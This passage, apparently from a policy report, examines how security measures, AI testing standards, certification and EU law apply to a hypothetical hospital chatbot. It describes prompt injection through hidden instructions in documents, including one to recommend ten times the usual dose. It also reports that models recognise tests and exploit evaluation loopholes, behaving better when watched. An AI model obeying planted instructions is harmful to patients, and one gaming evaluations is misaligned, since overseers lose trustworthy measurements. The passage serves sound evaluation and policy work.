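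The fall in Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities since 2019 is harder to attribute to Rust, because Google improved other protections in the same period and no comparable version of Android kept using C++. Still, the amount of new memory-unsafe code fell along with the vulnerabilities, and Rust is known to prevent memory-safety errors.

The one flaw in the Rust code shows why other protections still matter. It was in software that reads images, and it would have let data run past the end of a buffer. The mistake was in a section marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot fully check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections. Google fixed the flaw before release, and Android's memory manager would have made it impossible to exploit anyway, because it leaves guarded gaps next to large buffers.

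Rust also seems to have saved Google time. Vander Stoep compared only changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom use both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, Google undid Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. CISA and its partners had predicted in their joint guide that secure design would cost more at the start and less later, and these figures suggest that a large company can recover the cost quite early. The figures do not include the initial cost of training developers and building tools.

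### How the evidence compares

| | CISA pledge | CHERI | Memory-safe languages in Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence consists of | Companies' own progress reports | Prototypes and studies of past flaws | Flaws found in an operating system in wide use |
| What it compares | Nothing systematic | Past flaws with and without CHERI | 2019 with later years; Rust with C and C++ |
| Result | Some companies improved their products | Would stop about half to two-thirds of flaws | Over 77% fewer memory-safety flaws from 2019 to 2024 |
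| Main weakness | Nobody checks the reports | No live products as of July 2025 | One company, which did the counting itself |
| Measured effect on attacks | None | None | None |

The Android figures are the strongest evidence because they come from software that billions of people use and attackers constantly probe. CHERI's mechanism is well understood and its test results are promising, but it doesn't yet have a record in everyday use. The pledge may well have sped up some improvements, but the public evidence would look much the same if the companies had made them anyway.

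None of the three has shown that attackers break in less often. The Android data measure flaws rather than break-ins, so they support CISA's promise of fewer exploitable flaws but not the joint guide's promise of fewer successful attacks. Vander Stoep gives a plausible reason why fewer flaws would lead to fewer successful attacks. Attackers often combine several memory flaws to get past a system's defences, so making such flaws rare also makes the other defences more effective.

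Google's result may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. Google controls Android's code, employs many of the engineers who write it, and kept up the effort for six years. A small company that builds a hospital chatbot from other people's components can choose a memory-safe language for its own code, but has to accept the other components as written.

### Which attacks on AI systems these measures stop

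A hospital's chatbot needs software to open PDFs, search documents, manage logins and run the model. An attacker who finds a flaw in any of this software might steal patient data without typing a question. If the model runs on the same server, the attacker might also copy its weights.

| Attack on the chatbot | Pledge practices | CHERI | Memory-safe languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with a stolen staff password | Multi-factor authentication often stops it | No help | No help |
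| Send a malformed PDF that triggers a memory error | Fewer flaws and faster patching help | Usually blocks it | Prevent most such errors |
| Type a database command into a search box | Developers can eliminate this class of flaw | No help | Little help |
| Replace a drug protocol with a false one | Multi-factor authentication helps against outsiders | No help | No help |
| Hide an instruction in a document | No help | Cannot recognise it | No help |

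CHERI would give AI systems only limited protection at first. Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processors or other specialised chips, whereas Morello is a general-purpose processor. CHERI could protect the software that sends data to those chips, but the first commercial CHERI products are for small devices. A hospital is therefore likely to have CHERI in a connected camera or infusion pump before it has it in the server that runs its chatbot.

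None of the three approaches can stop *prompt injection*. When the chatbot opens a PDF with a hidden instruction, the program reserves enough memory for the text, copies it there and passes it to the model, just as it would with a genuine protocol. Every memory access is within its limits, so a CHERI processor would not block any of them, and the same program written in Rust would behave the same way.

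The pledge's goal of eliminating whole classes of flaws doesn't help much either. Cloudflare's *Demonstrating reduction of vulnerability classes*, a report from one signatory, explains that injection flaws arise when code and data mix. Current language models cannot keep the two apart, so even a company that signed the pledge in good faith would not know how to eliminate injection flaws from its chatbot. It could only limit the damage by restricting what the chatbot may do.

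## How standards support the testing of AI systems

Nobody can guarantee that the hospital's chatbot will ignore every instruction hidden in a document, so the hospital will want to know how often the chatbot obeys one. Suppose two laboratories each have it answer 200 questions from documents that contain a hidden instruction to recommend ten times the usual dose. One laboratory finds that the chatbot obeyed the instruction 6 times (3%), and the other finds that it did so 14 times (7%). Before acting on either figure, the hospital needs to know whether the two results really differ.

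### How much of the gap could be chance

The standard error of the difference between two failure rates *p* and *q*, each from *n* trials, is √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n). Here it is √((0.0291 + 0.0651)/200), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is the 4-point gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.3 to 8.3 points. Chance alone may explain the gap, because the interval includes zero, but the results do not prove that the laboratories agree, because it also includes a gap of 8 points.

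More trials would make a difference between the laboratories easier to detect. If the true rates were 3% and 7%, each laboratory would need about 460 trials for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,000 trials each and the same rates, the interval for the difference would shrink to between 2.1 and 5.9 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If a laboratory wrote only 20 documents and ran each one ten times, its 200 trials provide less information than 200 independent trials would, because a document that fools the chatbot once will probably fool it again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per document and ρ measures how alike the results of those runs are, from 0 to 1. With ten runs and a ρ of 0.5, the 200 trials are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. If both laboratories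 had worked this way, the interval would run from about −6 to 14 points. A test standard therefore has to require laboratories to report the number of different documents as well as the number of trials.

### How one chatbot can get two scores

The gap could also be real even though the chatbot is the same, because the laboratories may count failures differently. Both might have looked at the same 200 answers. In six, the chatbot recommended the dangerous dose. In eight others, it detected something odd and refused to answer the nurse's ordinary question. A laboratory that counts only dangerous answers reports 3%. One that also counts refusals, because the nurse got no help, reports 7%. Both rules are defensible, and running more trials would not remove the difference.

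*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on harmless tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material. An agent failed if it carried out any part of the planted instruction or refused the harmless task outright. This rule prevents an agent that refuses every task from getting a perfect score, but readers can't tell from the pass rate alone how many failures were dangerous.

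Prompting can have just as large an effect. If each attempt to mislead the chatbot succeeds 3% of the time, a laboratory that allows three differently worded attempts will see at least one success in about 8.7% of cases (1 − 0.97³), assuming the attempts are independent. A laboratory might also test a different system from the one the hospital uses, by leaving out the software company's standing instructions or giving the chatbot a tool that the hospital has switched off.

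Many laboratories use a second language model to score the answers, which adds another source of error. If that model caught every dangerous answer but wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones, a true failure rate of 3% would be reported as 6.9%.

| What a test standard has to fix | For the hospital's chatbot | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The property measured | Obeying a hidden instruction, or giving any unsafe answer | Laboratories answer different questions |
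| The task set | Who writes the documents, in which languages, and how hard the attacks are to spot | One laboratory uses easier attacks |
| Prompting and tools | Standing instructions, number of attempts, length limits, folders the chatbot can open | Laboratories test different systems |
| The scoring rule | How to count refusals and partly wrong answers; how to check an automatic judge | The same answers get different scores |
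| The sample size | Number of documents and of runs per document | Repeated runs pass for new evidence |
| The reporting of uncertainty | An interval, its method, and any trials left out | Readers mistake chance for a difference |

### What happened when governments compared results

In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested one model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Their results on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long they let the model write. Singapore's score for the same model then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the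 American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

Their results on a reading test were harder to reconcile. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked the model to reason step by step, and got 82.7. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3. Chance can't explain the gap, because the teams reported uncertainties of less than half a point. Neither result was a mistake. The American figure is a better guide to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British one to what a user who types a plain question will get.

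A later exercise included more countries and turned to AI agents. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two language models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked the verdicts. One judge disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the people, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. An agent's long series of actions is harder to judge than a chatbot's answer about a dose, so the hospital's laboratories might do better. But even a much smaller error rate could obscure a gap of four points.

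A separate part of the exercise tested hacking skills. The two models ran into faults in the testers' virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but some of those failures may reflect the test equipment more than the model. The testers also varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One model did worse at higher temperatures, while the other hardly changed. A standard that set the same temperature for every model could therefore favour some of them.

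### The network's first guidance

The institutes belong to a ten-member network that includes the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July, around the time members met in Seoul. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring, and it builds on earlier work from NIST.

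The guidance offers a sensible way to resolve the disagreement over the reading test. Evaluators should always score different models' answers by the same criteria, but they may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to measure its best performance. They should record each change and its effect. They should also check a judge model's verdicts against human verdicts on a representative sample, keep full logs, run each item several times, and report uncertainty.

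Evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a score need different questions for the score they report, since the prompt may suit only the questions it was tuned on. The network calls reusing the same questions one of the most common and serious mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result.

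That leaves few documents for measuring a rare failure. Out of 200, only 40 to 60 would count towards the final result, and at a failure rate of 3% the laboratory would expect one or two failures among them. To keep 460 documents for the final test, it would need between about 1,500 and 2,300 in total. The guidance describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, though, and says large collections can use a smaller share for tuning. It also recommends calculating the necessary sample size first, so the laboratory could find the problem before anyone paid for the test.

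The guidance would not fully cover the hospital's case. It leaves out red teaming, designing new tests and interpreting results, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for most of what is specific to testing agents. It is also only advice and sets no requirements that a laboratory could claim to have met.

Members of the network have addressed some of the gaps in separate posts, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole system instead of only its model. That matters for the hospital because the software around a model might act on an instruction that the model itself resisted. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to start with light tests and to ask which results would change a decision. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish as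 much as possible but hold back material that could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

### British tools and a new measurement centre

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models, in some cases before their release. Its 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If they reveal a worrying jump in ability, staff spend one or two weeks on manual work, such as finding better prompts and new attacks. The most serious cases get several weeks of expert red teaming and sometimes experiments on how much the model helps people with a task. The institute thought at the time that the science was too young for such tests to certify a system as safe.

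The institute also provides free testing tools. In May 2024, it released Inspect, a software toolkit for running and scoring tests. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tried Inspect for three months and then replaced its own software with it. METR, another evaluator, has built its testing platform on Inspect.

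The Engineering Playbook, released in 2026, covers what a laboratory needs besides the test itself, in five layers: running evaluations, isolating untrusted code, connecting to model providers, giving researchers a place to work, and hosting very large models. A new laboratory can adopt one layer without the others. Doing so could save months of work and prevent some of the accidental differences that the institutes had problems with in 2024.

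However, shared software can hide errors. If both of the hospital's laboratories use the same faulty scoring code, their results will agree but be wrong. Separate tools make it more likely that somebody will notice the problem, as the three institutes did when their mathematics scores did not match. Even with shared software, the people running it still choose the prompts, tasks and scoring rules.

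The argument for involving NPL is that measurement institutes have long dealt with this kind of problem for physical quantities. The government announced NPL's Centre for AI Measurement on 29 January 2026. According to Find a Tender, its contract is worth £10.5 million over four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* says the Centre is part of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, most of which the contract takes up. The Centre has to speed up the creation of testing tools, research good practice and performance measures (especially for highly capable systems), help companies develop testing products, and share knowledge. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) says it will also bring together the AI Security Institute, regulators and industry.

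The Centre is still deciding what to measure. In September, NPL asked the public for evidence to help choose the first testing problems, with a deadline of 9 October (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Crick points out that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results, and how far those results apply in the buyer's own setting. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* gave 10 November as the date of the opening event. *Getting the Measure of AI*, an NPL report on AI metrics by Wright, Clarke and colleagues (2026), summarises a meeting held in October 2025, before the Centre existed. As of early December, the Centre does not appear to have published any test methods.

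The contract's published targets are modest, and include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. The Centre could meet them without making any two laboratories' results more comparable. A better target would be to send the same AI system to several laboratories each year, publish how much their results differ, and see whether the differences shrink.

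### Singapore's tests of working systems

Singapore has gone furthest in testing the AI products that organisations use. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began a pilot that paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or about to go live, and its tester had to be independent of whoever built or ran it. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and most had a person checking the output.

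The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe tested a tool for Changi General Hospital that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. The tool extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of growths, and recommends follow-up under American medical guidelines. Experts supplied the correct answers for about 100 old, anonymised reports. SoftServe turned the guidelines into a computer program and compared the tool's facts and recommendations with the experts' answers.

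SoftServe found that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when several facts lead to the same follow-up. A test that scored only the recommendation would have passed those cases, even though the same mistake could harm another patient. The testers' own program also lacked rules for a few unusual cases, so the test needed checking too.

The work took about 30 hours, which a hospital could probably manage. But SoftServe warned that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, and gave 1,000 as an example of the number needed to predict real-world accuracy. The results are confidential, but if the tool had been right on 95 reports out of 100, its true accuracy could have been from about 89% to 98%. With 950 out of 1,000, the range would be about 93% to 96%.

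In the pilot, ready-made benchmarks were of little use except for checking public-facing applications for harmful content. Most testers needed data specific to the application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated unusual cases. The foundation advises testers to examine the steps inside a system as well as its final output, and to compare judge models' assessments with human ones.

The foundation and IMDA made the programme permanent in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026, it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Changi General Hospital returned to the programme with a chatbot much like the one in this example. It answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses, and Guardrails AI tested it. Vulcan tested a Thai company's internal chatbot in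 Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. AIDX tested a chatbot that gives emotional support to children and young people. A test of a customer service chatbot covered religious and royal sensitivities, and the foundation concluded from it that safeguards cannot simply be copied from one setting to another.

Each test ends in a published case study or report, so other organisations can learn from the methods. They learn less about how well the products work, because a case study can leave out the scores. The programme also does little to show whether testers agree with one another, because it pairs each application with a single firm. The foundation could find out by having two firms test the same chatbot independently, which would be especially useful now that Singapore is starting to accredit testing firms.

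Singapore wants to turn this experience into an international standard. On 20 April 2026, as the ISO and IEC committee on AI began a meeting there, IMDA and a sister agency promoted ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed document on testing generative AI. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind and says it should make test results easier to reproduce and compare. The project had already begun before the meeting, and DIN lists its start date as 12 September 2025.

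The document will be a Technical Specification, which needs fewer rounds of voting than a full standard. ISO lists it at an early stage, with a first draft from a working group. It will cover red teaming and the interpretation of results, both of which the network left out of its guidance, and it will contain requirements as well as advice. But it is limited to systems that take and produce text. Singapore's own programme has already gone beyond text, for example with a voice-based system that trains medical students to talk to patients.

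### Tests that models have already seen

Standardised tests that use a fixed set of questions soon lose their value. Models improve until all the good ones score near the top, as probably happened with the mathematics problems that the three institutes used in 2024. Published questions also end up in training data, so a model may have learned the answers instead of the skill. A model that can search the web or the test computer's files may also find the solutions there.

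A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In its guidance, the network tells evaluators to report any sign in a model's written output that it has recognised a test, but warns that a model may do so without writing anything about it.

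Suppose the hospital's chatbot obeys hidden instructions 7% of the time in normal use but 1% of the time when it recognises a test, and that it recognises half the tests. A laboratory will measure about 4%. Running 20,000 trials instead of 200 will narrow the confidence interval around 4%, making the wrong figure look more convincing.

Supporters of standards can reply that a standard need not specify the exact test questions. The rules of a driving test set out what the examiner marks but let the examiner choose the route. Similarly, a standard could require 500 attack documents that the developer has never seen, and specify how to write them, score the results, and report uncertainty. Laboratories could then replace the documents every few months without changing the standard.

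Replacing the test documents deals well with old and leaked questions, but it makes results from different years harder to compare. If a chatbot's failure rate rises from 3% to 6%, the chatbot may have got worse or the new documents may be more difficult. A laboratory can check by running both sets of documents on a reference model that never changes, such as a stored copy of an open-weight model. If the reference model's failure rate also doubles, from 5% to 10%, the new documents are the more likely cause. The reference model will also become outdated, so laboratories will have to replace it from time to time and run the old and new models side by side.

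Secret questions also make it harder for outsiders to check a result. A laboratory can reduce this problem by publishing each set of documents after retiring it. Other laboratories could then repeat the old tests and look for mistakes, though this would come too late for anyone who had already relied on the results.

The reply is much less convincing for models that recognise when they are being tested. A common method may even make tests easier to recognise, because tests with the same layout and simulated tools resemble each other. Participants in the joint exercise on agents recommended realistic tasks and tools partly for this reason. The hospital's laboratories could go further by testing a copy of the real chatbot with the hospital's own documents.

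The hospital would still be assuming that the chatbot behaves the same way on the wards as it did in the laboratory. It could check by planting harmless hidden instructions in the live system, such as one to end an answer with a particular word, and counting how often the chatbot follows them. If the chatbot had followed the same instructions much less often in the laboratory's tests, the hospital would have good reason to distrust the laboratory's other results too.

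## Certification, purchasing and law: how standards gain force

Suppose the tests show that the hospital's chatbot obeys 7% of the instructions hidden in its documents. The software company might fix this, or it might decide that the work costs too much. A voluntary standard gives the company a reason to fix it only if following the standard wins customers, lowers its costs or helps it avoid action by a regulator.

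### Self-declaration

The cheapest way for a company to claim conformity is to check its own product and announce the result. This is quick and does not require showing anyone confidential details. But a careless competitor can make the same announcement, so the claim is worth little unless somebody can check it later and punish a false one.

EU product law backs self-assessment with the threat of penalties. The makers of many everyday goods assess their own products, sign a declaration of conformity and keep a technical file that the authorities can demand. The EU's AI Act takes the same approach to most of the stand-alone systems it treats as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer carries out the assessment and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties.

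Standards can also affect who assesses an AI system. A company that makes a face recognition system may assess it internally if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it has to bring in an outside body. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still treat products assessed internally under harmonised standards as high-risk, although some companies had hoped they would not.

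### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A software company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, hires an outside certifier, which audits it in two stages. The auditors first read the company's policies and judge whether it is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow those policies. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

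The standard's annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and assessing a system's effects on people. The company writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. Auditors can challenge an omission, and they withhold the certificate until the company has dealt with any serious failure to meet the standard.

Auditors can look at only a sample of the records. Suppose a company has 40 AI products and released four without the risk assessment its own rules require. An auditor who picks five products at random has about a 57% chance of missing all four. A good auditor will concentrate on the riskiest products instead, but identifying them depends partly on the company having rated their risks correctly.

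The certificate names the company, the standard, the activities and sites covered, and the dates. The hospital should check the coverage closely, because one supplier's certificate may cover the whole company while another's may cover only a product line that the hospital is not buying. It should also ask for the statement of applicability.

Even a certificate that covers the chatbot does not show that the chatbot is safe. The auditors check whether the company has a process for finding and handling risks such as hidden instructions, but they do not test the chatbot with such attacks. The company decides how much risk it will accept, so it could measure the 7% failure rate, record it, judge it tolerable and still conform. It could also switch to a different language model the week after the audit. The general rules for certifiers of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, reflect this limit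 by forbidding companies to put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, where customers might think the certifier had approved the product.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. Certifiers had been able to offer these audits since ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so an early certificate may come from auditors who did not have to meet the newer requirements.

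### Who checks the certifiers

UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, reviews certifiers' files and watches their auditors at work. But certifiers can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation, so the hospital should check that its supplier's certifier is accredited specifically for AI management systems.

Even accredited certifiers have a conflict of interest, because the company seeking the certificate chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

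The researchers chose half of the plants at random. For these plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Because the plants were chosen at random, more honest plants could not have opted into the new system.

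Rechecking an audit of AI management would be harder than rechecking a chimney measurement, because a second auditor might reasonably judge the same risk assessment differently. But the auditor has the same incentive to please the client, and a large buyer or a regulator could remove it by choosing and paying the certifier itself.

### Purchasing conditions and insurance

A buyer can make a voluntary standard compulsory for its suppliers. The UK government has done this with Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic computer security. Since October 2014 it has required suppliers to hold the certificate for certain contracts, including some that involve personal data.

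Cyber Essentials has five groups of controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access control, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and a certifier reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. Companies have to renew either certificate every year.

Purchasing conditions reach companies that would never have volunteered to meet a standard, as long as the buyer is important enough to them. A government department usually is. A single hospital may not be, but hospitals can gain influence by agreeing on the same conditions. They can also set requirements that fit their needs more closely than a certificate does. For example, a contract could require the chatbot to obey no more than 1% of hidden instructions in a test with 1,000 new documents, and let the hospital withhold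 payment until it passes.

Insurers reward security with lower premiums. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost its insurer £100,000, which makes the expected cost £2,000 a year. If certified companies have half the risk, the insurer can take up to £1,000 off the premium without losing money, which is more than a small company pays for the basic Cyber Essentials certificate. The scheme also includes some cyber insurance for UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million that certify their whole organisation.

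The method works less well for AI. Insurers need years of claims data to learn whether companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cost them less, and the standard is only three years old. They also prefer losses that occur independently. If thousands of insured companies build their chatbots on the same rented model, one newly discovered attack could lead to claims from all of them at once.

### Do certified companies have fewer incidents?

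The UK government often reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without. Claims are better evidence than opinions because an insurer has paid out for a real loss. But careful companies are more likely to get certified, and they would probably have had fewer losses anyway.

This selection problem can produce a large difference in claim rates even if a certificate does nothing. Suppose that 1% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that 80% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of uncertified companies are. The claim rate will then be 1.8% for certified companies and 4.2% for uncertified ones. An insurer would see a 57% lower claim rate among certified companies and might credit the scheme.

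A gap of 92% is harder to explain by differences in care alone. It means that the uncertified group makes 12.5 times as many claims, so even if every certified company were careful and every other company careless, carelessness would have to make a claim 12.5 times as likely. This suggests that the controls do some good, unless the groups differ in other ways. For instance, large companies are bigger targets, and small ones whose policy came free with their certificate may not think to claim on it. The 92% figure, as usually quoted, is not adjusted for company size, industry or type of policy.

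DSIT's October 2024 impact evaluation of the scheme relied heavily on users' opinions. About four in five were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks, and about two-thirds believed that the certificate made them more competitive. People who had paid for the certificate and kept it were likely to think well of it, so these results may be skewed in its favour, as may those of the AI Standards Hub's user survey.

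Two other pieces of evidence at least partly avoid the selection problem. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), by Jose Such and colleagues, assessed whether the controls would protect the networks of four small companies against attackers using off-the-shelf tools to exploit 200 known vulnerabilities. It reported that the controls would wholly or partly deal with the great majority of these vulnerabilities. The study compared each network with itself, so differences between careful and careless companies could not affect the result. But it analysed what the controls should stop, and four companies cannot represent all the ways staff fail to apply them.

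St. James's Place, a wealth management company, required the businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus and reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Careless businesses had to certify along with careful ones, which removes most of the selection bias. Other causes are still possible, because the company had no comparison group and may have improved its security in other ways at the same time.

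Older management standards resemble ISO/IEC 42001 more closely than Cyber Essentials does, and researchers have studied them for longer. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were much less likely to close, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching accounts for differences the researchers could observe, such as size and industry, but not for differences in management quality.

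In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel used injury records that the US government collects from individual workplaces to test whether certification to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, made workplaces safer. Safer workplaces were more likely to certify in the first place, so a buyer who simply compared certified workplaces with the rest would have overestimated the effect of certification. After allowing for this initial difference, the researchers still found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

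Certification can also attract less trustworthy organisations. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) used independent safety ratings to compare websites with and without a well-known privacy seal, and found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The certifier did little checking, and the seal was most valuable to sites with reason to worry about their reputation. Without strict audits, therefore, a certificate is not even a sign of good behaviour.

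Nobody can yet repeat the study of workplace injuries for ISO/IEC 42001, because no authority collects comparable records of AI failures from individual companies. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. If the authorities let researchers match those reports with certificates, the researchers could check whether certified companies have fewer incidents, though they would need to treat the incident counts as cautiously as counts of vulnerabilities.

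### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The law can give a standard more force than any customer or insurer can. Since 1985, the EU has confined many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act follows this model, unlike the EU's earlier laws on data and online platforms.

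The process starts with a request from the European Commission. For AI, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It covers the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee. They can attend meetings and explain the law but do not vote or write the text.

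National standards bodies consult the public on each draft in a stage called the enquiry. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The checks include whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. Many provisions of EN 304 223, ETSI's security standard for AI, would have difficulty passing the check on wording.

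Citation gives companies that follow the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume they comply with the law unless they find evidence otherwise. The standard remains voluntary because companies may choose another method, but few will want to, since they would then have to show by their own arguments that they meet the law.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286, the first standard that the Commission cited for the AI Act, covers the quality management system that developers of high-risk AI need, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the presumption applies to Article 17 of the Act. A company that follows EN 18286 still has to show that its triage tool is accurate enough and can resist attacks.

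ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption, although it also deals with managing AI. According to the standards expert Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully in line with the Act. The Commission later explained that the two differ fundamentally in their idea of risk and in the purpose of the management system. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas companies can also use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to their own goals. Buyers could easily miss that a European standard does not automatically give the presumption, especially as CEN has drafted a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*.

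EN 304 223 does not give it either. A company can instead meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), high-risk AI systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

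### Missed deadlines and later dates

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) records that the standards missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025. Companies therefore faced having to comply in August 2026 without the standards meant to help them. In January 2026, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told members of the Parliament that the standards "are not ready" and gave this as the reason for allowing more time, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*.

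The EU then changed the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation adopted on 8 July 2026. The regulation cites the late standards as one reason that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It also mentions delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment systems.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and moves the deadline to August 2025 |
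| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce that drafts may skip the final vote |
| May 2026 | The draft on risk management goes out for enquiry |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus takes effect |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for stand-alone high-risk systems (previously August 2026) |
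| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (previously August 2027) |

The citation came about three years and five months after the first request, going by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It was still the only citation when the Parliament updated its briefing in October. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Makers of these models can use a code of practice, but following it does not give them the presumption of conformity.

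The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May. EN 18286 took a little under a year from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in spring 2027, leaving companies about seven months to apply it. That is little time for a company that also wants to redesign its product, and other standards are further behind.

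Late standards are also bad for patients. According to Legal 500, the Act will generally cover high-risk systems already on the market by the new dates only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards, with separate rules for systems meant for public authorities. Every month of delay lets more high-risk systems onto the market under the older rules.

### The case against leaving it to committees

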